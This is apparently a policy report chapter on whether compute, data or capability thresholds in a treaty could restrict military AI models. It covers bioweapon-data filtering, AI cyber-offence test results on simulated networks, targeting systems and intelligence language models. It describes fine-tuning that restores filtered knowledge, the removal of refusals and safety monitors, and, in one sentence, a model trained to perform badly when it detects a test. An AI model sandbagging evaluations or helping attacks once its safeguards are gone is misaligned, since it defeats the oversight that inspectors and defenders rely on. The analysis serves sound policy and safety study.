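Rathi and Radford removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous text, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute only about thirtyfold. Both effects grew with model size. A 7,000-fold reduction is larger than the thousandfold gap between the two compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110, so in some fields a limit on data could restrain models far more than a lower compute threshold would.

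This depends on the data staying out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning much better than models whose safeguards were added after training, since those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. By the formula, the fine-tuning took only about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, so even a much longer attempt would fall below any threshold discussed so far.

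Later results are less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tried suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining by following every 50 ordinary steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but one H100 could still do that fine-tuning in about half a minute.

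The two fine-tuning results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, an ability that can recover before the model knows many facts. The 100,000-token figure therefore probably understates how much data someone would need to restore useful knowledge.

Biological models provide similar evidence. The developers of Evo left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. Rivera reports that the model performed poorly on these viruses, but that someone fine-tuned it on the missing genomes soon after its release. The developers of ESM3 removed viral proteins from the training data for the publicly downloadable version, and it became much worse at predicting how well viruses would survive and spread.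 *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a fuller test, which compares Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning on the excluded viruses. The test measures how well the model handles viral sequences and how well it predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes.

Developers usually filter training data to stop outsiders who would struggle to replace what was removed, but a defence ministry already has that data. Its declaration that a base model is free of military material means little, because it can add the material later with a few hours of fine-tuning. A data test for military models therefore has to cover fine-tuning. An absolute limit of 10 billion tokens would miss a dataset of 305 million tokens, and a limit low enough to include it would also cover a great deal of minor work.

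A ministry could also keep the data out of training and let the model look it up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the questions. An intelligence agency could likewise connect an ordinary language model to a database of intercepted messages, and no test of training data would cover this.

The filtering experiments with language models concern knowledge expressed in text. Recognising a tank relies on visual skills that a model can also learn from civilian photographs of lorries and tractors, so leaving out military images may weaken this ability less than filtering text weakens a language model's knowledge.

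### Controlling data at its source

If a small dataset can restore an ability, controlling access to the data may be easier than measuring the data during training. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The levels grade types of pathogen data by how much they are likely to help a model gain dangerous abilities, and the rules would apply to newly created data. They think data controls may be among the most effective ways to slow the spread of such abilities, because computing power and code are widely available. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where scientists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

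*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions, also sorts content by risk. It recommends that developers remove one class of material from pretraining data and have models refuse all requests for it. Verified scientists could get access to a second class under their institution's oversight, but nobody has yet set up such verification systematically for AI and biosecurity.

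Rivera cites the US health research programme All of Us as a working example. It has three levels of access to people's genetic and medical data. For the upper two, a researcher's institution must sign a contract, and the researcher must pass a course and agree to a code of conduct. Rivera supports such controls for the most sensitive data but warns of their drawbacks. Restricting data that links a virus's genes to the severity of disease could make it harder to build a weapon, but it could also hinder vaccine research. Well-funded laboratories could get around the controls by producing their own data. This objection is stronger between states, since a government that loses access to a dataset can often pay to recreate it.

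The United States has tried to make that harder by controlling the instruments. BIS issued a rule in January 2025, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025), which restricts exports of two kinds of machine:

- flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of individual cells, if they have at least 26 detectors or channels or use spectral analysis
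- liquid chromatography mass spectrometers specially designed to study whole proteins

BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) describes the instruments as "highly suitable" for producing large, detailed datasets. BIS says it is concerned that other countries could use this data to train AI for military purposes, such as enhancing human performance and possibly developing biological weapons. Exporters can ship the instruments to close allies without a licence, but BIS presumes it will refuse licences for China. It exempted some machines that American regulators had authorised as medical devices. It expected the controls to add about 1,170 licence applications a year.

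The rule works on the same principle as export controls on AI chips, and has the same limits. It doesn't affect machines that a country already owns or can build, and it doesn't measure how much data anyone produces.

For military data, the equivalent instruments would be cameras, radars and radio receivers on satellites, aircraft and drones. Many of these are much more common than a cytometer with 26 detectors, and armies buy them for reasons unrelated to training AI. Labels may be the scarcer input for a targeting model, because drone video is of limited use until someone marks the vehicles in it. But this labeling takes trained people and ordinary computers, which no export rule could single out. Data for training hacking models is even harder to control, because a state can produce it by running a model against simulated networks.

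Grading the data would also be difficult. Governments could agree in principle that radar recordings of a rival's aircraft belong at a higher level than public photographs of parades. But to apply the grades, each government would have to describe its recordings, and even the description could show a rival which of its aircraft had been tracked.

Controlling data at the source would most affect states that buy satellite images abroad, because sellers could refuse to supply the images or forbid their use in training. The major military powers already collect data with their own satellites and listening stations, so they would have to accept limits on using it.

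## Applying a threshold to cyber-offence models

A cap on training cyber-offence models may have no separate training run to apply to. The models that did best in 2026 at finding flaws in software, writing exploits (working ways to take advantage of a flaw) and breaking into networks were general-purpose ones, which can also write ordinary software and do office work.

### Trained for hacking, or good at it anyway

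Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, seems to have become good at hacking as a by-product of general skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the ability followed from improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The ability came quickly. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181.

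This is a developer's account of its own model, not an experimental result. The word "explicitly" also does not rule out a good deal of security material in the training data, since web data includes reports of software flaws and code that exploits them. Measuring how much that material contributed would require training a second model without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described a coding model that was the company's first "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The model solved 77.6% of a set of hacking exercises, up from 67.4% for its predecessor. But its score on a test of general command-line work rose even more, from 64.0% to 77.3%, so the targeted training may not explain the gain on the hacking exercises. The vulnerability training was only one part of making a general coding model, and OpenAI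 did not publish the compute used for either.

Companies often make specialised security models from general ones. Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026) describes one such model as a version of OpenAI's flagship fine-tuned for defensive work, with fewer refusals for vetted professionals. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is a smaller example of the same approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable refuses some cybersecurity tasks, but the two share a training run, so a cap can't permit Fable and forbid Mythos.

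Specialised versions have no obvious lead over general models. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security variant, both completed the same simulated attack in their best attempts.

### What the ability draws on

Models learn to hack from at least three kinds of training data, the largest of which is ordinary code. A model that has learned how programs manage memory or check passwords can detect mistakes in either, whether it is used for code review or for an attack. Almost all of this code was written for purposes unrelated to security.

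A much smaller body of material describes known flaws. It consists of public catalogues, security advisories, corrected code and researchers' write-ups. Administrators use it to decide what to fix, and attackers use it because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for known flaws that many users had yet to patch.

Practice environments are programs or simulated networks that a model can try to break into while a computer scores the attempt. Security students learn on similar exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. One collection for testing models, CyberGym, contains 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. A developer can use such a collection to test a finished model or to provide rewards in reinforcement learning.

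Even a user's request may not show what the work is for. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or planning to attack it. The same ambiguity affects a data rule on a much larger scale.

### The UK's tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence on what these models can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

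That network was small and weakly defended, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in training), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

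AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help.

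| Range | Model | Runs that finished the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

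Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no human or AI responded to incidents. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A set-up error gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had a single narrow goal.

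A defence ministry with a security team on watch would be a harder target. But AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Other tests show a smaller leap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, found that success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. On AISI's range, the same two models look like a complete failure and a complete success, so the choice of test would matter a great deal if a treaty relied on one.

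### Applying the compute test

Outsiders know little about how much compute it took to train these models. According to IT之家's report of a statement by Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, but Mythos may be an exception. The lack of public information makes it hard to check Heim and Koessler's first condition, that ability should rise reliably with compute.

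A low cap would cover far too much. A programming assistant with 30 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, so a cap of 10^23 would forbid it. Raising the cap to 10^26, the figure in the 2023 executive order's cyber clause, would allow the assistant but could also permit some of the strongest hacking models. A cap of 10^25 might separate the two groups better today, but it would apply to nearly all frontier AI, including models that firms use for medicine or customer service. It would then be a general cap on AI, which states might want for other reasons but could adopt without a cyber rule.

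Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes another way around a per-model threshold, which is to combine several models. Researchers combined six openly available language models and beat the larger GPT-4o on a test of following instructions. The experiment did not test cyber-offence, but a ministry could try the same method with several models that each stay under the threshold.

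A cap on training compute also doesn't limit how much a state uses a model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, but if we assume 1 trillion active parameters, a run would take about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. The compute for one training run at the 10^23 cap would then be enough for nearly 700 attacks. At AISI's prices, a million dollars would buy about 6,000 attacks.

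### Applying the data test

A data test has to define cyber data, and the three kinds of material suggest three definitions. The table applies them to three made-up but realistic models. The first is a frontier model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, of which 3 trillion are code and 20 billion are about security. The second is the 30-billion-parameter programming assistant, trained on 2 trillion tokens of code and 15 billion about security. The third is an 8-billion-parameter base model that a developer trains further on 5 billion tokens about security. In each case, one-twentieth of the security material is working exploit code. The table's figures are domain compute, and those above a threshold of 10^23 are in bold.

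| What counts as cyber data | Frontier model | Programming assistant | Security specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All code | **1.8 × 10^25** | **3.6 × 10^23** | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| All security material | **1.2 × 10^23** | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| Working exploit code | 6 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^19 |

Counting all code covers the programming assistant and misses the security specialist, which is the wrong way round. Counting only exploit code covers nothing.

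The middle definition looks better because it covers the frontier model and not the assistant, but this is mainly due to the frontier model's size. Its developer could drop a fifth of the security material, which would bring the model down to 9.6 × 10^22, just below the threshold. If Anthropic is right about where the ability comes from, the model would still be nearly as good at hacking.

A test based on the share of training data that is security material also fails. That share is 0.1% for the frontier model and 100% for the specialist's further training, so a rule requiring a majority would cover only the specialist, presumably the less dangerous of the two. Even the specialist would reach the compute threshold only if the rule also counted the compute used to train its base model.

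These tests also miss practice environments, because the model generates its attempts during reinforcement learning and the developer doesn't collect them as a dataset beforehand. A developer could declare every file in the training data and still leave these environments out.

### A capability test as the trigger

If neither compute nor data identifies the dangerous models, a treaty could require testing models directly for dangerous capabilities. Article 51 of the EU AI Act is a precedent. Harned notes that it also lets regulators classify a model by "indicators and benchmarks", regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

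*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes a trigger that companies could share. A model would need stronger safeguards once it finished The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero. Before testing, the evaluators would fix the number of attempts, the software through which the model acts and a budget of 100 million tokens. The budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Higher triggers would cover models that find unknown flaws by themselves and those that break into well-defended networks.

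Anterola and colleagues use a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the results, to avoid acting on one lucky run. The trigger fires when the bottom of the interval is above zero. But with the method they name, a single success in ten attempts puts the bottom at about 0.25%, so one lucky run still sets off the trigger. A real margin would require a higher cutoff, such as 5%, which they reject partly because people would dispute the number. A model that fails all ten attempts could also still have a true success rate of up to 31%, and a state could try a failed attack again.

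Two models had passed this trigger by April, before the proposal appeared. Negotiators would have to use a harder test or ask states to give up models they already have. The Astra models solved Zero Energy, a natural choice for a harder test, on first use, though AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. A treaty that names one range could be out of date before governments ratify it, but letting an inspectorate keep writing harder ranges would give it the power to move the limit.

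Capability tests also come late, because they can only be run once there is a model to test. Testing checkpoints during training would shorten this delay, and the May results for Mythos Preview are a reason to keep testing after release. But a ministry whose model fails the treaty's test would already have the weights, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had deleted every copy.

AISI could run its test because OpenAI gave it a model with the safeguards off. A military would be much less willing to give inspectors that kind of access. Its model might have learned from security flaws that the state has kept secret, and inspectors could discover those flaws by watching the model attack a realistic network. The military could also train the model to perform badly when it recognises a test.

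### How developers define the levels

States might hope to borrow a definition of dangerous cyber ability from the companies, which have written safety policies with such levels in them. Anterola and colleagues compared three in July:

| Developer | Level | What puts a model there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
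| OpenAI | Critical | Devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal, or exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind | One level | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None | The company's February policy dropped cyber, which an earlier version had left undecided |

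OpenAI bases its levels on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much harm would follow, so a model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. The other two companies have no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Companies rely heavily on private tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has reached a level.

In February, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber capability as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. On The Last Ones, the model completed about 11 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, also released that month, completed 16, but Anthropic had no cyber level to assign it.

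Sources differ even on simple counts. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI, give 2 of 10. Both counts would meet a threshold of one success, but only AISI's would meet a threshold of 25%.

Views on cyber thresholds have converged somewhat. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, which makes a common standard feasible at that level. AISI's December results support OpenAI's own judgement that both Astra models are Critical. But no existing body can compel the audits or punish a company that fails to meet a shared standard. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

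### Limiting practice environments

Another option is to limit offensive training directly, by forbidding states to run reinforcement learning in environments that reward breaking into networks. This would apply to the one kind of training that a military has a special reason to do. In the earlier example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million attempts took 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which one server with eight H100 chips could finish in under seven weeks. Inspectors would therefore need to look at the software and its records as well as the chips.

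Many simulated networks have uses other than training offensive models. Armed forces use them to train staff, and AISI uses its ranges to measure how dangerous models are. The number of attempts offers a way to tell testing from training. AISI's December test needed 24 attempts from the two Astra models, whereas training takes far more, each followed by changes to the model's parameters. A treaty could allow these environments but forbid updating a model on the results, or allow updates only up to a declared number of attempts.

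The effect of a limit on cyber-offence training depends on how models usually acquire offensive skills. The limit would cover the direct training that OpenAI describes, though defensive models learn to find flaws in much the same way. It would have done little to restrict Mythos Preview if general improvements were enough to produce that model's cyber skills. A state could also improve a model's planning and coding on civilian tasks, then use those skills to attack networks later.

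### Limiting the removal of safeguards

A general-purpose model is most useful to an attacker when it doesn't refuse requests. Developers already control who gets such versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI reserves the version with fewer cyber refusals for approved security users. States could agree to forbid fine-tuning that removes these refusals, or to forbid companies from supplying models with fewer refusals to armed forces.

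A compute threshold would not help enforce the first rule, because this fine-tuning takes very little compute and removing some safeguards takes none. OpenAI trains the model to refuse and also uses separate programs to monitor for suspicious activity. Whoever runs the model can switch those programs off without changing its parameters. A ministry that trains its own model need not add safeguards at all.

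The supply rule is more promising, because companies keep customer records that a government can inspect. It would still not cover openly released models, whose safeguards anyone with the weights can remove, or the ordinary versions that companies offer to the public. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a foreign agency might still get considerable help by trying repeatedly.

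### The defenders' objection

People who protect networks use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, so a cap on cyber ability would slow them too. OpenAI reports that its Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks counted more than 500,000 fixes. Geller reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (2026) that Wiz, a Google subsidiary, also offers free scanning to infrastructure operators. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026), Geller describes similar gains for internet-connected devices.

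Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first but are now a standard part of defence. A cap that froze models at today's level might therefore lock in a period when attackers do relatively well.

One reply is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. In April, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and an attacker with a similar model could have found and used them before they were fixed. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, which is why Anthropic gave the model first to companies and open-source developers who maintain important software. A temporary cap would give those maintainers more time to fix flaws, provided rival states kept to it.

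A narrower cap might also allow much of the defensive work. Epoch AI separates finding flaws from developing exploits for them, and Opus 4.6 was much better at finding them. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 real bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, but the model could hardly ever exploit the flaws. A cap based on a test of exploit development, such as the one in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), could in principle permit a model like Opus 4.6 and stop one like Mythos Preview. Defenders would still lose something, because a working exploit is often the quickest proof that a flaw is serious. The two models were also only about two months apart, so a developer trying to improve code review could easily exceed the cap by accident.

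Negotiators could instead cap only models that belong to armed forces. This would spare civilian defenders, but it would not cover the strongest hacking models in the December tests, which were civilian. A ministry could also avoid the cap by buying access to a company's model, which would be cheaper than training its own.

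## Applying a threshold to targeting and intelligence models

Militaries train separate models for targeting and intelligence, unlike for cyber-offence, so a cap would at least have training runs to apply to. Many of these runs are small, though, and governments collect much of the data themselves from drones and intercepted messages.

### How much compute targeting takes

In targeting software, a detection model draws a box around each object it recognises in an image and adds a label, such as "tank", with a confidence score. Fusion software combines readings from different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, to work out whether they show the same vehicle. A ranking model then puts possible targets in order, for example by how valuable they are or how likely they are to be enemy forces.

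Published figures for civilian detectors give a fair idea of the compute involved. YOLOv8x, the largest standard version of an open detector that Ultralytics released in 2023, takes about 2.6 × 10^11 operations to process one image of 640 by 640 pixels, and about three times as many to train on it. Training it for 500 passes through COCO, a public collection with 118,000 training photographs of everyday scenes, would take about 4.6 × 10^19 operations, less than a two-thousandth of a 10^23 threshold. The smallest version, which would suit the computer on a cheap drone, takes a thirtieth of that.

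Ranking people can take far less compute. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to list tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The developers had trained it to pick out people with characteristics associated with membership of an armed group. Its size isn't public, but training a hypothetical network with 1 million parameters on 100 passes through records of 2 million people would take 1.2 × 10^15 operations, if each record counts as one token. A single Nvidia H100 could do that in about three seconds.

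+972 reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time and that soldiers treated its output like a human decision. The danger came from how the army used that output, which no compute figure would have reflected.

### Project Maven and the footage from Ukraine

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects automatically in drone video, starting with 38 kinds of object. According to press reports from December 2017, its first training set had more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, which would make it not much larger than COCO. The Pentagon has published little about the data since then.

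Palantir's Maven Smart System now uses commercial language models as well as detectors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier and that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

Far more is public about the war in Ukraine, because both sides want developers to use their footage:

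| Reported in 2026 | Data | Who may use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 June | More than 500,000 hours of drone footage, added to an existing training dataset | NATO and Ukrainian users |
| 11 August | 5 million frames on Avengers Labs, a platform of Ukraine's defence ministry | Ukrainian defence companies |
| 25 August | Avengers Labs | Britain, as the first foreign partner |
| 25 September | Avengers Labs | Up to 12 British defence companies |
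| 12 October | Combat data on a Russian defence ministry platform | More than 40 organisations that make or develop drones and other uncrewed systems |

The June figure comes from Zavadska's *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (2026). The American company Enabled Intelligence planned to use that footage for models that let drone swarms find targets autonomously, according to Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Texty reported the August opening in *Українські оборонні компанії отримали 5 млн фото з поля бою*. The Russian entry comes from *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) by Sputnik, a state outlet with an interest in making the platform look popular.

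*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors supply the Avengers platform with images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The 70% figure is the ministry's own and doesn't measure how often the systems mistake something else for a target.

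Training on even this much data takes little compute. Training YOLOv8x on all 5 million frames for 100 passes would take about 3.9 × 10^20 operations, which a server with eight H100s could do in about a day and a half. Under a cap of 10^23 operations per model, a ministry could retrain the detector from scratch every day for eight months before its total compute reached the cap for one model.

### Capping labelled military images

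Since compute hardly limits detectors, negotiators might try to cap the number of military images instead, but they would first have to decide what to count. At 30 frames per second, 5 million frames is only 46 hours of video, while 500,000 hours is 54 billion frames. The smaller collection may well be more useful for training detectors if people have chosen varied frames and labeled the objects in them. Counting labeled objects would therefore make more sense than counting frames or hours.

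A cap on labels would still be easy to evade. Once a detector has learned from the first 100,000 labelled images, it can label the rest, and people only need to correct its mistakes. This would get past a cap that counted only labels made by people, while a cap on all labels would require a state to count millions of bounding boxes that software drew and may have deleted.

The cap would also need a definition of military objects. COCO's categories already include people, trucks, boats and aeroplanes. Self-driving car companies label vast amounts of road video, and mapping companies do the same with overhead images. xView, a public dataset from 2018, contains satellite images with about 1 million labelled objects of 60 kinds. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released it partly to help with disaster relief, but a model that can find trucks and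 damaged buildings after an earthquake can also find them in a war.

A developer can therefore use civilian images to teach a model to find vehicles, and use military images only to teach it to tell a tank from a lorry. That last step needs far fewer images than training from scratch. A cap on images low enough to prevent it would have to be well below the 150,000 that Maven began with, and would also restrict models that look for unexploded shells or count destroyed vehicles for a war-crimes inquiry.

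A cap on military training images could make strikes less discriminate. A state that may label only 10,000 images will probably label enemy tanks rather than ambulances and farm machinery that look like military vehicles from above. If it uses the resulting detector anyway, it may strike those civilian vehicles by mistake.

Shared platforms could make a limit on the quantity of training data practical for companies. Under the British arrangement, the companies can train on the footage but can't take it out of Ukraine's protected system, as Mukhina explains in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026). The platform's operator could therefore record how many frames each company uses for each model. The ministry would have to want such a limit, and it would not restrict the ministry itself, which has the original footage.

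### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Language models for intelligence can take much more compute to train than detectors. The best-documented example is from Unit 8200, a cyber and surveillance unit in Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. Three Israeli security sources confirmed to +972, Local Call and the Guardian that the unit was building a large language model. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has used it.

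The unit wanted its own model because existing ones could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects. OpenAI also refused to give the unit direct access for use on its closed network. After October 2023, the unit drew on reservists who worked on language models at technology companies.

One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a public lecture that the aim was to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever had. Transcripts of phone calls are scarce online, so even a casual call about meeting outside a school was useful for training.

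Nobody has published the model's parameter count or said whether the unit started from an existing base model, so any estimate of the compute rests on assumptions. If the unit further trained a 70-billion-parameter model and each word averaged 1.3 tokens, the data would amount to 130 billion tokens and training would take 5.5 × 10^22 operations, just over half of a 10^23 threshold.

Other reasonable assumptions change the answer a lot. A model with 7 billion parameters would take only 5.5 × 10^21 operations. But language models built mainly for English tend to split Arabic words into more tokens. At 2.5 tokens per word, the 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.05 × 10^23 operations and exceed the threshold.

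The same unit already used smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls and to identify people who expressed anger at the occupation. According to intelligence sources, these models helped increase arrests significantly. A cap that stopped the large model would have left these tools in place.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT, a Chinese model for military questions and answers, needed far less compute. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe making it by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, on about 100,000 dialogue records. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, according to The Japan Times (2024).

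The paper's abstract does not give the length of the records. If each had 1,000 tokens and the developers trained on them once, fine-tuning took about 7.8 × 10^18 operations. One H100 could do that in under five and a half hours, for about $10 at the rental price used earlier. Three passes would cost about $30.

Accounts differ on which base model ChatBIT used, which matters if a rule counts the base model's compute. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) links ChatBIT to Llama 2 but gives a training set of 1 trillion tokens, which matches the original LLaMA-13B. That model took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations to train. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so its 13-billion-parameter version took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. ChatBIT would therefore fall below a threshold of 10^23 operations if its base was the original model and above it if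 its base was Llama 2, although the military contributed the same tiny amount of training in either case.

It is unclear how much ChatBIT achieved. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat Vicuna-13B, another LLaMA-based model, by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four measures. These measures compare a model's wording with a reference answer, so they don't test whether an analyst would make better decisions with the model. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power. In the Reuters report carried by the Ghanaian Times, Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Pineau had a reason to play the story down, since Meta had released the base model, but the point about size is fair.

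Developers can also combine small models with simulation. Cheung describes an experiment at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state arms maker, in which Llama 2 chose how to jam enemy radar and smaller models adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. In simulation, this raised the jamming score by about 25% to 31%. A threshold on the language model's training might miss most of that work.

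ChatBIT also shows that intelligence models don't always depend on secret data. Zhang and colleagues collected the dialogue records online, so a rule that applied only to intercepted or classified material would have missed the model.

### American plans to train on classified data

American agencies have mostly let commercial models read secret documents without training on them, but that may change. In early 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would hold the data and a copy of the model, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Company staff would see the data rarely, and only with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first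 test how well models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The contracts provided for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and allowed the companies to receive military test datasets and briefings on operations. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026 to put their models on its classified networks. These agreements do not establish that any company has yet trained a language model on classified files.

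Intelligence agencies give each analyst only the secrets the job requires, so they have reason to hesitate before training a model on everything. Such a model could reveal any of those secrets to anyone who asks the right question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, who gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq who could ask for the real names of agents in Asia.

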